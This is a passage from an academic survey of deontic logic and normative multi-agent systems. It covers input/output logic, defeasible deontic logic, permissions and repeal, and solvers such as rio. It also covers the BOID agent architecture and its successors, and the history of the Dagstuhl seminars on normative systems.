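1. Any set that includes the ban on dogs outputs "no dog", which contradicts the facts. This eliminates four of the eight possible subsets.
2. The largest of the other four contains both norms about signs. Only (dog, sign) applies, so the output is "a sign", which is consistent with the dog.
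3. The remaining three are parts of that set, so they are not maximal.

One set is left, and its output is that there ought to be a sign. If there were no dog, all three norms would be kept, and the output would be that there ought to be neither a dog nor a sign.

The owner learns from this what to do next. It is less useful to an inspector, because the output no longer includes the ban on dogs. As Steen notes, constrained output omits violated obligations even if they are in principle still in force. To find the violation, the inspector could also run simple-minded output and compare it with the facts.

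One of Makinson and van der Torre's own doubts about the method is that its result depends on how the norms are worded. If the norms are "there should be no fence and no dog" and "if there is a dog, there should be a fence and a sign", and there is again a dog, the method discards the first norm and outputs a fence and a sign. But if the first norm were written as two, "no fence" and "no dog", the ban on fences would remain and conflict with the duty to put one up. This would give two maximal sets, one requiring a fence and the other forbidding it. Splitting every compound requirement in advance would at least make the treatment uniform, but they remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

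### Exceptions and violations

*Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic* (Li, Yu and van der Torre, DEON 2025) identifies a more basic problem. Another version of the cottage rules forbids fences, requires one beside a cliff, and requires any fence to be white. A fence beside a cliff breaks no rule, because the cliff is an exception. A white fence anywhere else breaks the ban, but it is better than a fence of another colour. Constrained output handles both cases by dropping norms until the contradiction disappears, which does not always give the right answer.

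In their example, a variant of Chisholm's story, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming, and ought not to tell them if he does not go. Jones stays at home. One maximal set of norms contains the duty to tell and the other contains the ban on telling, so constrained output does not settle whether he ought to tell them. Most people would say that he ought not to.

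In their repair, a general norm carries over to a more specific situation only if the norms do not forbid that situation. Staying at home is forbidden, so the general duty to tell does not carry over, and nothing conflicts with the ban on telling. But in the version built on simple-minded output, if Jones also had a general duty to lock his front door, that duty would not carry over either. Staying at home would release him from every general duty that no norm restates for people who stay at home.

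A program could instead test whether one norm is an exception to another. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, uses three conditions, the last of which comes from Yao-Hua Tan and van der Torre. A norm overrides a more general one if:

- the two requirements conflict,
- its condition is more specific, and
- its condition is compatible with what the general norm requires.

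The cliff rule is an exception to the ban on fences, because there can be a cliff without a fence. The rule about white fences applies only when there is a fence, which already violates the ban, so it is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the ban stays in force. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre (2013) adds a burden-of-proof rule that an unfulfilled obligation counts as violated unless a more specific obligation overrides it. The rule is meant to give criminals as few opportunities as possible to pass off a crime as an exceptional case.

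### Defeasible deontic logic

Guido Governatori and others developed a system in which the author of the rules states the exceptions. It extends defeasible logic, which Donald Nute, one of the invited speakers at Bologna, had introduced. It has these ingredients:

- **Strict rules** have no exceptions, for example "a terrier is a dog".
- **Defeasible rules** normally hold, but contrary evidence can defeat them. With ⇒<sub>O</sub> for obligation, "order ⇒<sub>O</sub> pay" means that a customer who places an order normally ought to pay.
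- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- **A priority relation** states which rule wins when two conflict.

To derive an obligation, the program looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks that every opposing rule either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger supporting rule. If neither side wins, the program draws no conclusion.

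Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, also use chains of obligations. The formula a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and, if someone violates that obligation, b becomes obligatory as compensation. They represent part of an Australian statute on consumer credit like this, with ⇒<sub>P</sub> for permission:

- r₁: ⇒<sub>O</sub> no credit activity ⊗ pay 2,000 penalty units
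- r₂: licence ⇒<sub>P</sub> credit activity
- r₂ is stronger than r₁

If someone lends money without a licence, the condition of r₂ fails, so the ban in r₁ is in force. The lender has broken the ban, so the program moves along the chain, and the lender owes 2,000 penalty units. If the lender has a licence, r₂ applies and defeats r₁, so the lending is permitted and the lender owes no penalty.

Chains also affect who counts as compliant. In one of their examples, a customer ought to pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. A customer misses the first two steps and pays with 10% interest. If the contract consists of three separate rules, the customer has violated two of them. If it is a single chain, the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) applies the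 same principle to medical processes, which can contain violations and still comply as long as someone compensates for each one.

How far compensation can go depends on the definition chosen. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines it recursively, so a customer who also breaks the obligation to compensate can make up for that too. The paper also mentions a stricter, non-recursive definition, under which the 10% would come too late to count as compensation.

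Treating compensation as compliance works better for contracts than for offences. It implies that an unlicensed lender who pays the 2,000 units has complied with the credit statute, though only to a low degree. The statute also provides for a criminal penalty of 200 units, two years in prison, or both, which the formula does not include.

Governatori and colleagues prove that their logic has linear complexity, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the computing time. Conditions and conclusions are simple statements or their negations, and the program settles each conclusion by comparing the rules for and against it, without searching through subsets of the norms. This speed helps in checking business processes, because the obligations in force can change at every step and a process can run in many ways. Researchers later used the logic in the normative supervisor, a program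 that checks the actions of a learning agent.

For the cottage with a dog, the logic derives both that there ought to be no dog and that there ought to be a sign. It avoids the explosion because the rule "if there is no dog, no sign" applies only if there is in fact no dog. The violation also remains visible, unlike in constrained output. However, the logic does not reason by cases, so a clerk who knows only that a parcel contains batteries or perfume gets no instruction about labels.

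### Conflicts and priorities

Some conflicts between norms involve neither an exception nor a violation, as when two authorities give opposite orders. Constrained output then yields several maximal sets of norms, and the designer chooses how to combine them. Credulous output includes whatever is obligatory under at least one set, and skeptical output includes only what is obligatory under all of them. If one order requires b and another forbids it, credulous output contains both demands and skeptical output contains neither.

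Priorities can determine which set is preferred. In a puzzle that Parent and van der Torre take from John Horty, a priest tells someone to turn on the heating, a bishop says to open the window, and a cardinal says not to open the window if the heating is on. At most two of the three orders can be obeyed together. The cardinal outranks the bishop and the bishop outranks the priest, so the preferred set leaves out the priest's order, and the person ought to open the window.

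Sometimes the system follows the weakest norm. In a medical example with the same structure, the strongest norm is that a patient who has chemotherapy ought to have a high enough white blood cell count. The next is that a patient with certain test results ought to have chemotherapy, and the weakest is that a patient with the same results ought not to have it. Normally the system follows the first two norms. But if it is impossible to keep the count high enough, giving chemotherapy would break the strongest norm, so the system follows the weakest one and postpones the treatment. According to Parent and van der Torre, doctors usually do the same, while most other formal approaches would still prescribe the chemotherapy.

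### Three kinds of permission

The simplest kind of permission is negative or weak permission, which exists wherever the norms contain no prohibition. Positive or strong permission exists only where the rules explicitly permit something, and it is most useful for making exceptions. Suppose a law bans U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. If the exception were an obligation rule that defeated the ban, drivers who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. Governatori and colleagues therefore use either a defeater, which blocks the ban without requiring anything, or a special rule for permission.

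It is harder to determine what else the rules permit when they explicitly permit one thing. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish two answers. Suppose an office permits its staff to enter the archive, and a norm forbids them to enter it except by the front door.

- **Forward permission** treats an explicit permission as an obligation for the sake of the calculation. If staff had to enter the archive, they would have to use the front door, so using the front door is permitted too. This is the answer a member of staff needs. Permissions apply only one at a time, so someone who may take July off and may take August off does not automatically get both months.
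- **Backward permission** protects an action from future bans. If a manager banned the use of the front door, staff would have no lawful way into the archive, although the rules explicitly permit them to enter it. The ban would make the rules incoherent, so the manager should not add it. This is the answer a legislator needs.

SDL has only the negative kind, so it cannot distinguish a door that the rules explicitly protect from one that they have never mentioned.

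### Repealing a norm

Repealing a duty can require a choice between norms. Suppose visitors to a country ought to register, and anyone who registers ought to show a passport. Under reusable output, these norms imply that visitors ought to show a passport. Parliament then decides that they need not show one. The duty follows from the two norms together, so parliament has to give up either the norm about registration or the norm about passports, and logic does not determine which.

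Carlos Alchourrón and Makinson started from this kind of problem in the early 1980s, when they studied how to remove a regulation together with whatever implies it. With Peter Gärdenfors they generalized this into a theory of how to give up a belief, published in 1985, which became the standard account of belief change. Makinson and van der Torre later brought its method back to norms in constrained output. Repealing the passport duty and working out what to do about the dog both involve finding the largest sets of norms that do not have an unwanted consequence. But a repeal is permanent, while the ban on dogs applies again as soon as the dog leaves.

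In defeasible deontic logic, parliament could instead add a stronger rule that permits visitors not to show a passport. Both old norms would then stay in force for everyone else. Neither method determines whether a visitor who refused to show a passport last year still owes a fine. The system can determine this only if it also records when each norm was in force and whether the repeal applies to the past.

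### Norms or rankings of worlds

*Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007) argues that norms rather than ideality should be central to the semantics of deontic logic. Its problems include when a set of norms is coherent, how to handle conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations, how to revise and merge sets of norms, and how to treat permissions and constitutive norms. Pigozzi and van der Torre extended the list to fifteen in 2017, adding problems about agents and games.

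Repeal is a reason to represent the norms themselves. The single norm "no dog and no cat" has the same ideal worlds as the pair of norms "no dog" and "no cat", so a model that contains only the ideal worlds is the same in both cases. But someone who wants to allow dogs can delete "no dog" from the pair, while deleting the single norm would allow cats as well. Constrained output depends on how norms are worded, which troubled Makinson and van der Torre, but this dependence is useful here because legislators repeal rules as written.

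Parent defends the older approach, the semantics of dyadic deontic logic, which ranks worlds from better to worse. Parent thinks rankings are particularly good at representing contrary-to-duty obligations, and explicit norms are good at representing exceptions. The main objection to rankings comes from Horty, who uses three rules of etiquette: do not eat with your fingers, put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, so the ranking makes it obligatory not to be served any, even though the rules only make an exception for it.

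Parent first stops counting a general obligation as violated when a more specific one overrides it. Eating asparagus with one's fingers is then as good as eating soup with a spoon, so the ban on asparagus disappears. But the general rule against eating with one's fingers disappears too, because people eat with their fingers in some of the best worlds.

The second step therefore adds another ranking, from more to less normal, and a statement that people are not normally served asparagus. To evaluate the rule against using fingers, we compare only the most normal worlds where people use their fingers with the most normal worlds where they don't. None of these worlds contains asparagus, so the rule holds and using one's fingers violates it. The duty to use a napkin still applies when asparagus is served, because nothing overrides it.

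This answers Horty's objection, but the designer has to state what is normal as well as what is obligatory. That is easy for asparagus, which is rare, but would be less natural for an exception that applies half the time. Parent also constructs both rankings from explicit lists of rules, which concedes much of what Hansen and colleagues wanted. He proves that the part of the system dealing with obligation can be translated faithfully into constrained input/output logic, so the choice between norms and rankings is less stark than the debate suggests.

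### Solvers

Few working programs existed for input/output logic in its first two decades, and Steen knew of none for the constrained version. Steen's program, rio, fills this gap by translating the calculation into a series of propositional satisfiability problems, for which fast software already exists.

Earlier programs could check whether a particular obligation was in the output. Rio computes a finite list of formulas from which the whole output follows. An agent in an unfamiliar situation needs such a list, because it might otherwise overlook an obligation it had not thought to check. Once the agent has a plan, checking single obligations is enough.

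Checking a single obligation is coNP-complete without constraints. A wrong "yes" has a short refutation, but finding it may take a very long time. With constraints, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the program also has to search for the right subsets of norms. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this complexity by using a simpler language.

Programmers can also write rules directly in deolingo, which extends answer set programming with deontic reasoning. Pedro Cabalar and Ovidio Manteiga presented it at DEON 2025, according to dblp. Answer set programming descends from the logic programming that Sergot's group used for the British Nationality Act. The programmer writes rules, including rules that hold unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them.

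Steen has so far applied rio only to small illustrative examples. A much larger test would be DAPRECO, a knowledge base that encodes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in a version of input/output logic. DAPRECO's rules use variables for people and data, whereas rio works with whole statements, so somebody would first have to extend rio or translate the rules.

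## Agents that weigh obligations against desires: BOID and its successors

A program like rio can work out what an agent ought to do, but the agent still has to decide whether to do it, and it may have its own plans and wishes. Many researchers describe such decisions with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg's *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* traces the model to work by Michael Bratman, Daniel Dennett and others. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to do or bring about, and intentions are the aims and plans it has committed to. The agent updates its beliefs with what it observes, considers what to do next, revises its intentions, acts, and repeats the cycle. Intentions make its behaviour more stable because it does not reconsider every decision in each cycle.

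The original model has no place for norms. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) takes up Frank Dignum's argument that agents are autonomous and can therefore violate their obligations. An agent may want something else more, or two norms may conflict so that it has to drop one. The paper uses this argument against one explanation of why programmers seldom represent norms explicitly, which is that a program already models ideal behaviour and should never break a rule, just as it should never fail. *Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) had already proposed principles and architectures for agents that deliberate about norms. This work dealt with the agent's own reasoning, whereas the governors of an electronic institution control an agent from outside, whatever its design.

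### Four components and a loop

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, Joris Hulstijn, Zisheng Huang and Leendert van der Torre developed it at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. Each of its four components is a set of conditional rules of the form a ↪ w. In the obligation component, "conference ↪ cheap room" means that an agent who goes to the conference ought to take a cheap room. The rules resemble the pairs of input/output logic. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) later showed how that logic can specify what each component does.

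The agent also has a set of observations, which no rule can override, and a priority function, which gives every rule a number. The lowest number goes first. The agent then runs a loop:

1. Start with the observations and everything that follows from them.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a ↪ w is applicable if a is in the current set and the negation of w is not.
3. Apply the applicable rule with the lowest number, adding w and everything that follows.
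4. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

The final set, called an extension, goes to a planner, which looks for actions that would make it true. After acting, the agent updates all four components and observes the world again.

The words "anything new" in the last step correct a slip in the 2001 definition. Under that definition, a rule remains applicable after the agent has applied it, so the agent would keep choosing the same top-priority rule and never reach the others. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) added the condition that a rule is applicable only if its conclusion is not already in the set.

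Their example shows why an agent reapplies its belief rules after every step. The agent intends to go to Washington for a conference. It ought to take a cheap room, but it wants to stay close to the conference site. It believes that cheap rooms are not close and that close rooms are not cheap. If obligations come before desires, the agent adds "cheap room", its beliefs then add "not close", and the desire no longer applies. If desires come first, it adds "close", its beliefs add "not cheap", and the obligation no longer applies. If the second agent did not reapply its belief rules, it would also add "cheap room" and pass its planner the goal of a cheap room close to the conference site, which it believes does not exist.

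### From 24 orders to six

The simplest priority functions put all the rules of one component before all the rules of the next. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but the BOID group considered only the six orders that start with beliefs, which it called realistic. Beliefs must override intentions because an agent whose car has broken down should give up its intention to drive somewhere. Beliefs must also override desires. Suppose an agent would like a long holiday but believes that it can't get time off work and that without time off there will be no holiday. If it applies the desire first, it ends up with an extension in which it goes on holiday without time off, which is wishful thinking.

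Agent types in BOID are named according to which attitudes override others. A stable agent, also called "simple-minded", puts intentions before both obligations and desires. A social agent puts obligations before desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse.

| Order | Stable? | Social or selfish? |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | yes | social |
| BIDO | yes | selfish |
| BOID | no | social |
| BODI | no | social |
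| BDIO | no | selfish |
| BDOI | no | selfish |

(The name BOID thus stands both for the whole architecture and for one of the six types. Dastani and van der Torre also use "stable" more loosely, for any agent that puts intentions before desires, and this adds BOID to the stable types.)

Suppose an agent already intends to go to a conference this weekend, ought to visit its mother-in-law, and cannot do both. Let c stand for attending the conference and v for the visit. The observation is ¬(c ∧ v). The intention and the obligation are unconditional, so both are applicable at the start.

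| Step | BIOD | BOID |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(c ∧ v) | ¬(c ∧ v) |
| First rule applied | the intention, which adds c | the obligation, which adds v |
| What follows | ¬v | ¬c |
| The other rule | the obligation no longer applies | the intention no longer applies |
| Result | goes to the conference | makes the visit |

Both agents are social, but the BIOD agent breaks its obligation because it had already decided to do something else. Broersen and colleagues intended this result, writing that even social agents can violate obligations if they are not open-minded enough to reconsider an earlier intention.

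As in constrained input/output logic, the BIOD agent's result doesn't mark the violation, so finding it takes a separate check. Without that check, the agent has no reason to apologise unless someone has written a further rule for the case where it doesn't visit.

An order can also be partial. If an agent's type specifies only that beliefs come first and desires second, it doesn't determine whether the conference or the visit takes priority. The loop then branches and produces one extension for each. With partial orders included, there are 19 realistic types, ranging from agents that only put beliefs first to the six in the table.

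### Al, Bob and Chris

Ties between rules are useful, as Broersen and colleagues illustrate with a case from earlier work by Dignum and others. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he can't do both. There is also a norm that Al should tell Bob if he does not intend to keep his promise.

Most conflict-resolution methods in artificial intelligence look for a minimal conflict, the smallest set of rules that cannot all be satisfied. Here that set contains only the two promises. The norm about telling Bob conflicts with neither of them and applies only once Al has decided to let Bob down. But it should still affect the decision, because leaving Bob's task undone may hardly matter, while leaving him uninformed would give Al a reputation for being unreliable.

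The full version of BOID therefore builds every extension before it chooses. With the two promises at equal priority, Al has two:

- do Bob's task, and not Chris's
- do Chris's task, not Bob's, and tell Bob

The second extension shows what follows if Al chooses Chris. If Al also believed that he had no way of reaching Bob, the rule about telling Bob would not apply, and this extension would leave Bob uninformed. Al can see this before he commits himself, whereas an agent that settled the conflict between the promises as soon as it arose would find out only afterwards.

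A further component selects one of the extensions and sends it to the planner. If the planner finds no feasible way to carry it out, the component sends the next best one. The extension the agent settles on becomes its prior intentions for the next round. Broersen and colleagues list six ways to choose among extensions, including choosing at random, preferring the extension with more desires in it, and preferring the one that overlaps most with the others, but concede that all have drawbacks. None of the six reflects how bad it is to leave Bob uninformed, which was the point of the story. They suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules but leave this for later research.

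### Three motives and three booksellers

Dignum, David Kinny and Liz Sonenberg approached the weighing of motives more directly in 2002. They separate desires from goals, which many BDI theories had run together. Desires may be impossible or inconsistent with each other, but an agent's goals must be achievable together. Goals are the result of a decision, and desires are only one of the things that go into it. The others are obligations, which an agent usually takes on towards particular others, for example by ordering something, and norms, which come with membership of a group. (The distinction is theirs. In most of the work described so far, obligations follow from norms.)

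In the main example, a software agent has to buy a book and ends up committed to three sellers: $40 to Amazon, $35 to eBay, where its bid has won, and $28 to a broker called El Cheapo. Its owner wants one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order may cost $10. Failing to pay eBay would damage the owner's public reputation, while dropping El Cheapo would cause only private annoyance.

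| Motive | Preferred seller | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | El Cheapo | cheapest, even at $38 with Amazon's fee |
| Obligation | Amazon | largest direct penalty for not paying |
| Norm | eBay | public commitments take priority |

Dignum and colleagues point to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no general method of merging several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single ranking always prevails. The usual solution is to drop that condition and put the motives in a fixed order. An agent that always puts obligations first is "dutiful", and one that always puts desires first is "hedonistic". BOID's six types also use a fixed order.

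This solution is crude because a selfish BOID agent will break any promise, however serious, for any desire, however slight, when the two conflict. The priority function can rank individual rules instead of whole components, and Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing components into smaller parts for this purpose, but then the designer has to rank the parts. Dignum and colleagues consider putting everything on one numerical scale, but object that the weights would stay the same in every situation. Ten dollars matters less to someone with a high income, and an obligation matters more when owed to someone the agent knows and trusts.

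They instead propose choosing whichever option at least two of the three motives favor. This rule works well for a choice between two options but fails for the three booksellers, since each motive favors a different one. In the end the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee, discovers that the eBay seller had misdescribed the book, cancels that bid and buys from El Cheapo. This satisfies every motive, but only because the facts happened to allow it.

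### Comparing plans before acting

BOID chooses goals first and then looks for a plan. Another group of researchers left the BDI agent's goals and plans unchanged and used norms to choose between the plans. They named their design ν-BDI, where the Greek letter nu stands for both "norms" and "new". *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) explains the design using a flood as an example.

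Area 1 contains high-risk buildings and the water is rising. The agent's plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate everyone to another area, and send in emergency services from a third. There are two norms. Nobody may evacuate people into an unsafe area, and emergency services must come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. The plan can be filled in six ways:

| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send from nearby | Score |
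|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | broken | kept | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | broken | kept | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | broken | broken | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | kept | kept | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | kept | broken | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | kept | broken | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth option. To find it, the agent has to simulate each version of the plan step by step, because the norms in force can change along the way. At the start, nothing forbids moving people to area 2, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, and the ban comes into force just before the evacuation.

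The table counts only norms, but the full formula scores a plan by adding the value of the goals it achieves and a fixed amount for each norm it fulfils, then subtracting a fixed amount for each norm it violates. A valuable enough goal can therefore justify a violation, which makes this approach more flexible than BOID's fixed orders. Meneguzzi and colleagues imagine rescue vehicles that normally keep to rules about altitude and right of way but may risk breaking them to reach a critically ill survivor. However, the formula as they define it gives every violation the same weight, so two minor breaches count for more than one serious one. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds.

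An earlier system by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck suppressed any plan that would violate a prohibition the agent had accepted. Its norms could cover either one very specific version of a plan or all versions, so it was difficult to ban evacuation to area 2 without banning all evacuation. ν-BDI avoids this by attaching numerical limits to a norm, such as "areas 2 to 4".

### A programming language with deadlines

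In *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012) presented N-2APL, a programming language for norm-aware agents, meaning agents that can weigh their goals, norms and possible sanctions before choosing a plan. An organisation sends the agent obligations, each with a deadline and a sanction. For example, a reviewer must return the review of an assigned paper before the conference notifies the paper's authors, or be blacklisted. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal, with a priority that depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction.

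It then has to draw up a schedule. Some plans need its full attention, such as reviewing a paper, and only one of these can run at a time. Others can run alongside them, so the agent can eat a sandwich on a train while it reviews. A plan fits into the schedule only if it can finish by its deadline:

- next start time + total time needed − time already spent ≤ deadline

Suppose a family emergency leaves the agent time for only one of two reviews. The agent deals with the emergency first, then writes the review that would bring the heavier sanction if left unwritten, even if the other is due earlier.

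Alechina and colleagues borrow two special cases from BOID: social agents, which put all obligations before all goals, and selfish agents, which do the reverse. Otherwise the programmer can rank goals and sanctions individually. The ranking has no quantities, so avoiding one severe sanction always takes priority over avoiding any number of milder ones. For example, an agent might miss ten workshop deadlines to meet one for a major conference, which may be a mistake. In ν-BDI, by contrast, small violations add up. Alechina and colleagues chose a ranking without quantities to keep the agent's deliberation tractable, and they show that it becomes intractable otherwise.

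Other researchers connected such agents to the institutions that issue the norms. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues joined N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for programming organisations, so that agents could deliberate about whether to obey norms that a separate program imposed and enforced with sanctions. They believed they were the first to implement a complete framework of this kind. Lee, Padget and colleagues, in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, extended another agent language, Jason, so that agents could take account of norms while running.

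BOID itself was used less in practice. Its designers wrote a prototype in Prolog and ran their examples on it. Meneguzzi and colleagues say few systems adopted it because it lacked robust implementations, richer rule languages require much more computation, and designers find it hard to foresee how a large set of rules will interact. The later designs have better software, but there is little evidence for them either. The flood scenario is hypothetical, and the reviewer is a worked example. Neither shows how a designer would write and rank the rules for an agent with hundreds of obligations.

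### Drinking, driving and the dentist's new car

Broersen listed further problems at a meeting in Luxembourg on deontic logic in the coming decade. One example in Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, involves only four rules. I intend to go to a party. If I go, I would like to drive. If I drive, I intend not to drink. If I go, I ought to drink with my friends. Take a BIOD agent, for which intentions come first, then obligations, then desires:

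1. The intention to go to the party applies.
2. The intention not to drink does not apply yet, because nothing says that I will drive.
3. The obligation to drink applies.
4. The desire to drive applies.
5. The intention not to drink now has its condition, but the agent has already settled on drinking.

The agent drinks and drives. The rule that should have prevented this outranks both the obligation and the desire, but its condition becomes true too late. The loop always applies the highest-ranked rule applicable at the moment and never goes back to reconsider driving once the agent has decided to drink.

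Chisholm's story is also a problem for BOID. Suppose the agent ought to help the neighbours but intends not to. If intentions and obligations have equal priority, the loop gives two extensions. In the first the agent helps and tells them so, and in the second it does neither. (The slide shows the agent telling them without helping in the first extension, which no order of the rules can produce.) Broersen accepts only the second. BOID gives only that extension if intentions outrank obligations, but Broersen does not consider ranking the obligations among themselves a solution.

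Broersen suspects that the four components are less alike than their common rule format suggests. They differ in what philosophers call direction of fit: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires, obligations and intentions are supposed to make the world fit them. Suppose some economists predict inflation and others deflation, and either would lead to a downturn. BOID produces two extensions, and both contain the downturn, but the two predictions undermine each other, so the shared conclusion seems poorly supported. Now suppose I want to study in Amsterdam and also in Utrecht, and housing is hard to find in both. The rules have the same structure, yet here it seems reasonable to conclude that I will have trouble finding a house.

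In another example, I would like to go to the dentist to see the dentist's new Tesla, and I believe that going means pain. BOID derives that there will be pain, even though I have not decided to go. Putting beliefs first does not prevent this, because it only stops desires from contradicting beliefs, and a desire can still trigger a belief rule.

Broersen also questioned why BOID's planner comes after conflict resolution, since an agent can end up resolving conflicts over things it has no means of bringing about. Dynamic logic and stit logic represent what agents can do, but Broersen remarked that they and BOID "have never gone together very well".

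Broersen held that the moral content of a BOID agent is in its obligation rules and comes from the programmer who wrote them. A rule such as "help your neighbour" is too specific to serve as a moral foundation, since somebody would have to write another one for every similar situation. An agent could learn its rules from examples, but Broersen thought this would lead to moral relativism. Broersen tentatively proposed adding a fifth component containing general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but did not say how to formalise them, and asked whether logicians could build agents only for legal contexts and not for ethical ones.

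### Reasoning backwards from a purpose

Two years later, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), at Utrecht University, addressed some of these problems in *BOID\** by adding abductive rules, which an agent uses in reverse. An ordinary rule leads from a fact to an action, whereas an abductive rule leads from a purpose to what it requires, as in "in order to have dinner, buy pasta" and "in order to buy pasta, go to the supermarket". Obligations and desires now take only the abductive form, while beliefs and intentions can take either.

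The change prevents one kind of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have it only if the café has some. If these are written as ordinary rules, the desire adds "I have decaf", and the belief then adds "decaf is available". In BOID\* the agent reasons from the desire to its precondition and forms a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available, without concluding anything about whether it is. If the agent firmly believes that there is none, it adds an intention not to pursue the coffee.

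The main example concerns priorities. An agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, sees a child drowning. In the original BOID, the designer would give the rule about drowning children a higher priority than the rule about promises. The agent would do the right thing, but nothing in its rules would explain why. BOID\* builds two chains from purposes:

- save a life → help the child → there is a drowning child
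- do not break promises → meet the friend → there is a promise

The agent ranks the purposes, and saving a life comes first. It therefore forms the intention to help if a child is drowning, and gives its earlier intention to meet the friend the lowest priority. Pandžić and colleagues consider this a better explanation of the agent's choice because it refers to values. The approach also brings planning into the deliberation, as Broersen had wanted, because each chain includes the conditions for carrying it out.

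The designer still stipulates the ranking of the two purposes. An agent with these rules would put any life before any promise, and the rules include no reason for doing so. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace such priorities with rules about rules, which could, for instance, rank obligations above desires in some situations but not in others.

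## The Dagstuhl seminars and how the field defined itself

BOID and its successors deal with how one agent responds to norms it already has, while social laws and electronic institutions deal with whole societies of agents. In 2005 Guido Boella (University of Turin), Leendert van der Torre (then in Amsterdam) and Harko Verhagen (Stockholm University) began a series of meetings for people working on these subjects. The first was a two-day symposium in Hatfield, England. Five week-long seminars followed at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

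| Meeting | Organisers or editors | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield, April 2005 | Boella, van der Torre, Verhagen | What is a normative multi-agent system, and what are typical examples? | A double journal issue with a first definition |
| Dagstuhl, March 2007 | Boella, van der Torre, Verhagen | How do the disciplines differ in their concepts of norms? | A second definition and a list of ten research challenges |
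| Dagstuhl, March 2009 | Boella, Pablo Noriega, Gabriella Pigozzi, Verhagen | How can norms regulate human and artificial systems? | Ten guidelines |
| Dagstuhl, March 2012 | Giulia Andrighetto, Guido Governatori, Noriega, van der Torre | Where does the field stand, and where should it go? | A book of seven chapters |
| Dagstuhl, March 2015 | Amit Chopra, van der Torre, Verhagen, Serena Villata | How do norms bear on social computing, governance and agreement technologies? | A plan for a handbook |
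| Dagstuhl, April 2018 | Mehdi Dastani, Jürgen Dix, Verhagen, Villata | What does it mean for an autonomous system to be responsible? | A working paper on responsibility |

The symposium was part of the annual convention of AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence. AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) contain the organisers' introduction and 13 papers, on subjects as varied as emotions, international joint ventures and self-organising networks. Fariba Sadri and Marek Sergot, who had worked on the British Nationality Act program, each co-wrote one of the papers.

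The organisers of the first seminar wrote in its announcement, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), that the field had no common theory, so many researchers were inventing their own. The proceedings support this, with one paper on choosing which trees to fell when thinning a forest, another on administrative controls in Dutch public health insurance, and a third on conviviality in digital cities.

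### Four definitions and one marketplace

The organisers started from two older definitions and added two of their own:

- **Meyer and Wieringa (1993):** systems in whose behaviour "norms play a role" and which one can describe or specify only with normative concepts.
- **Jones and Carmo (2001):** "sets of agents whose interactions are norm-governed". The norms prescribe how the agents should ideally behave, and allow for the possibility that they don't.
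- **The "normchange" definition (2005):** a multi-agent system "together with normative systems". The norms are "explicitly represented", and each agent chooses whether to obey them. Rules in the normative systems also settle by what procedure, and how far, agents may change the norms.
- **The "mechanism design" definition (2007):** a multi-agent system organised by mechanisms to "represent, communicate, distribute, detect, create, modify, and enforce norms", to deliberate about them, and to detect when agents violate or fulfil them.

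The dates of the last two definitions are easy to confuse. Researchers credit the normchange definition to the 2005 symposium, but it is not in the symposium's proceedings. There the organisers quoted Jones and Carmo's wording to define what they called normative multi-agent systems. A year later, Boella and colleagues rejected that wording and published the normchange definition instead. The introduction to the 2007 seminar's proceedings repeats it. Dagstuhl's record of the proceedings, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007), in *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, gives a publication date six days before the seminar began, which would explain why the mechanism design definition is missing. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, by Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), gives that definition and reports that the participants agreed on it only after four days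 of discussion.

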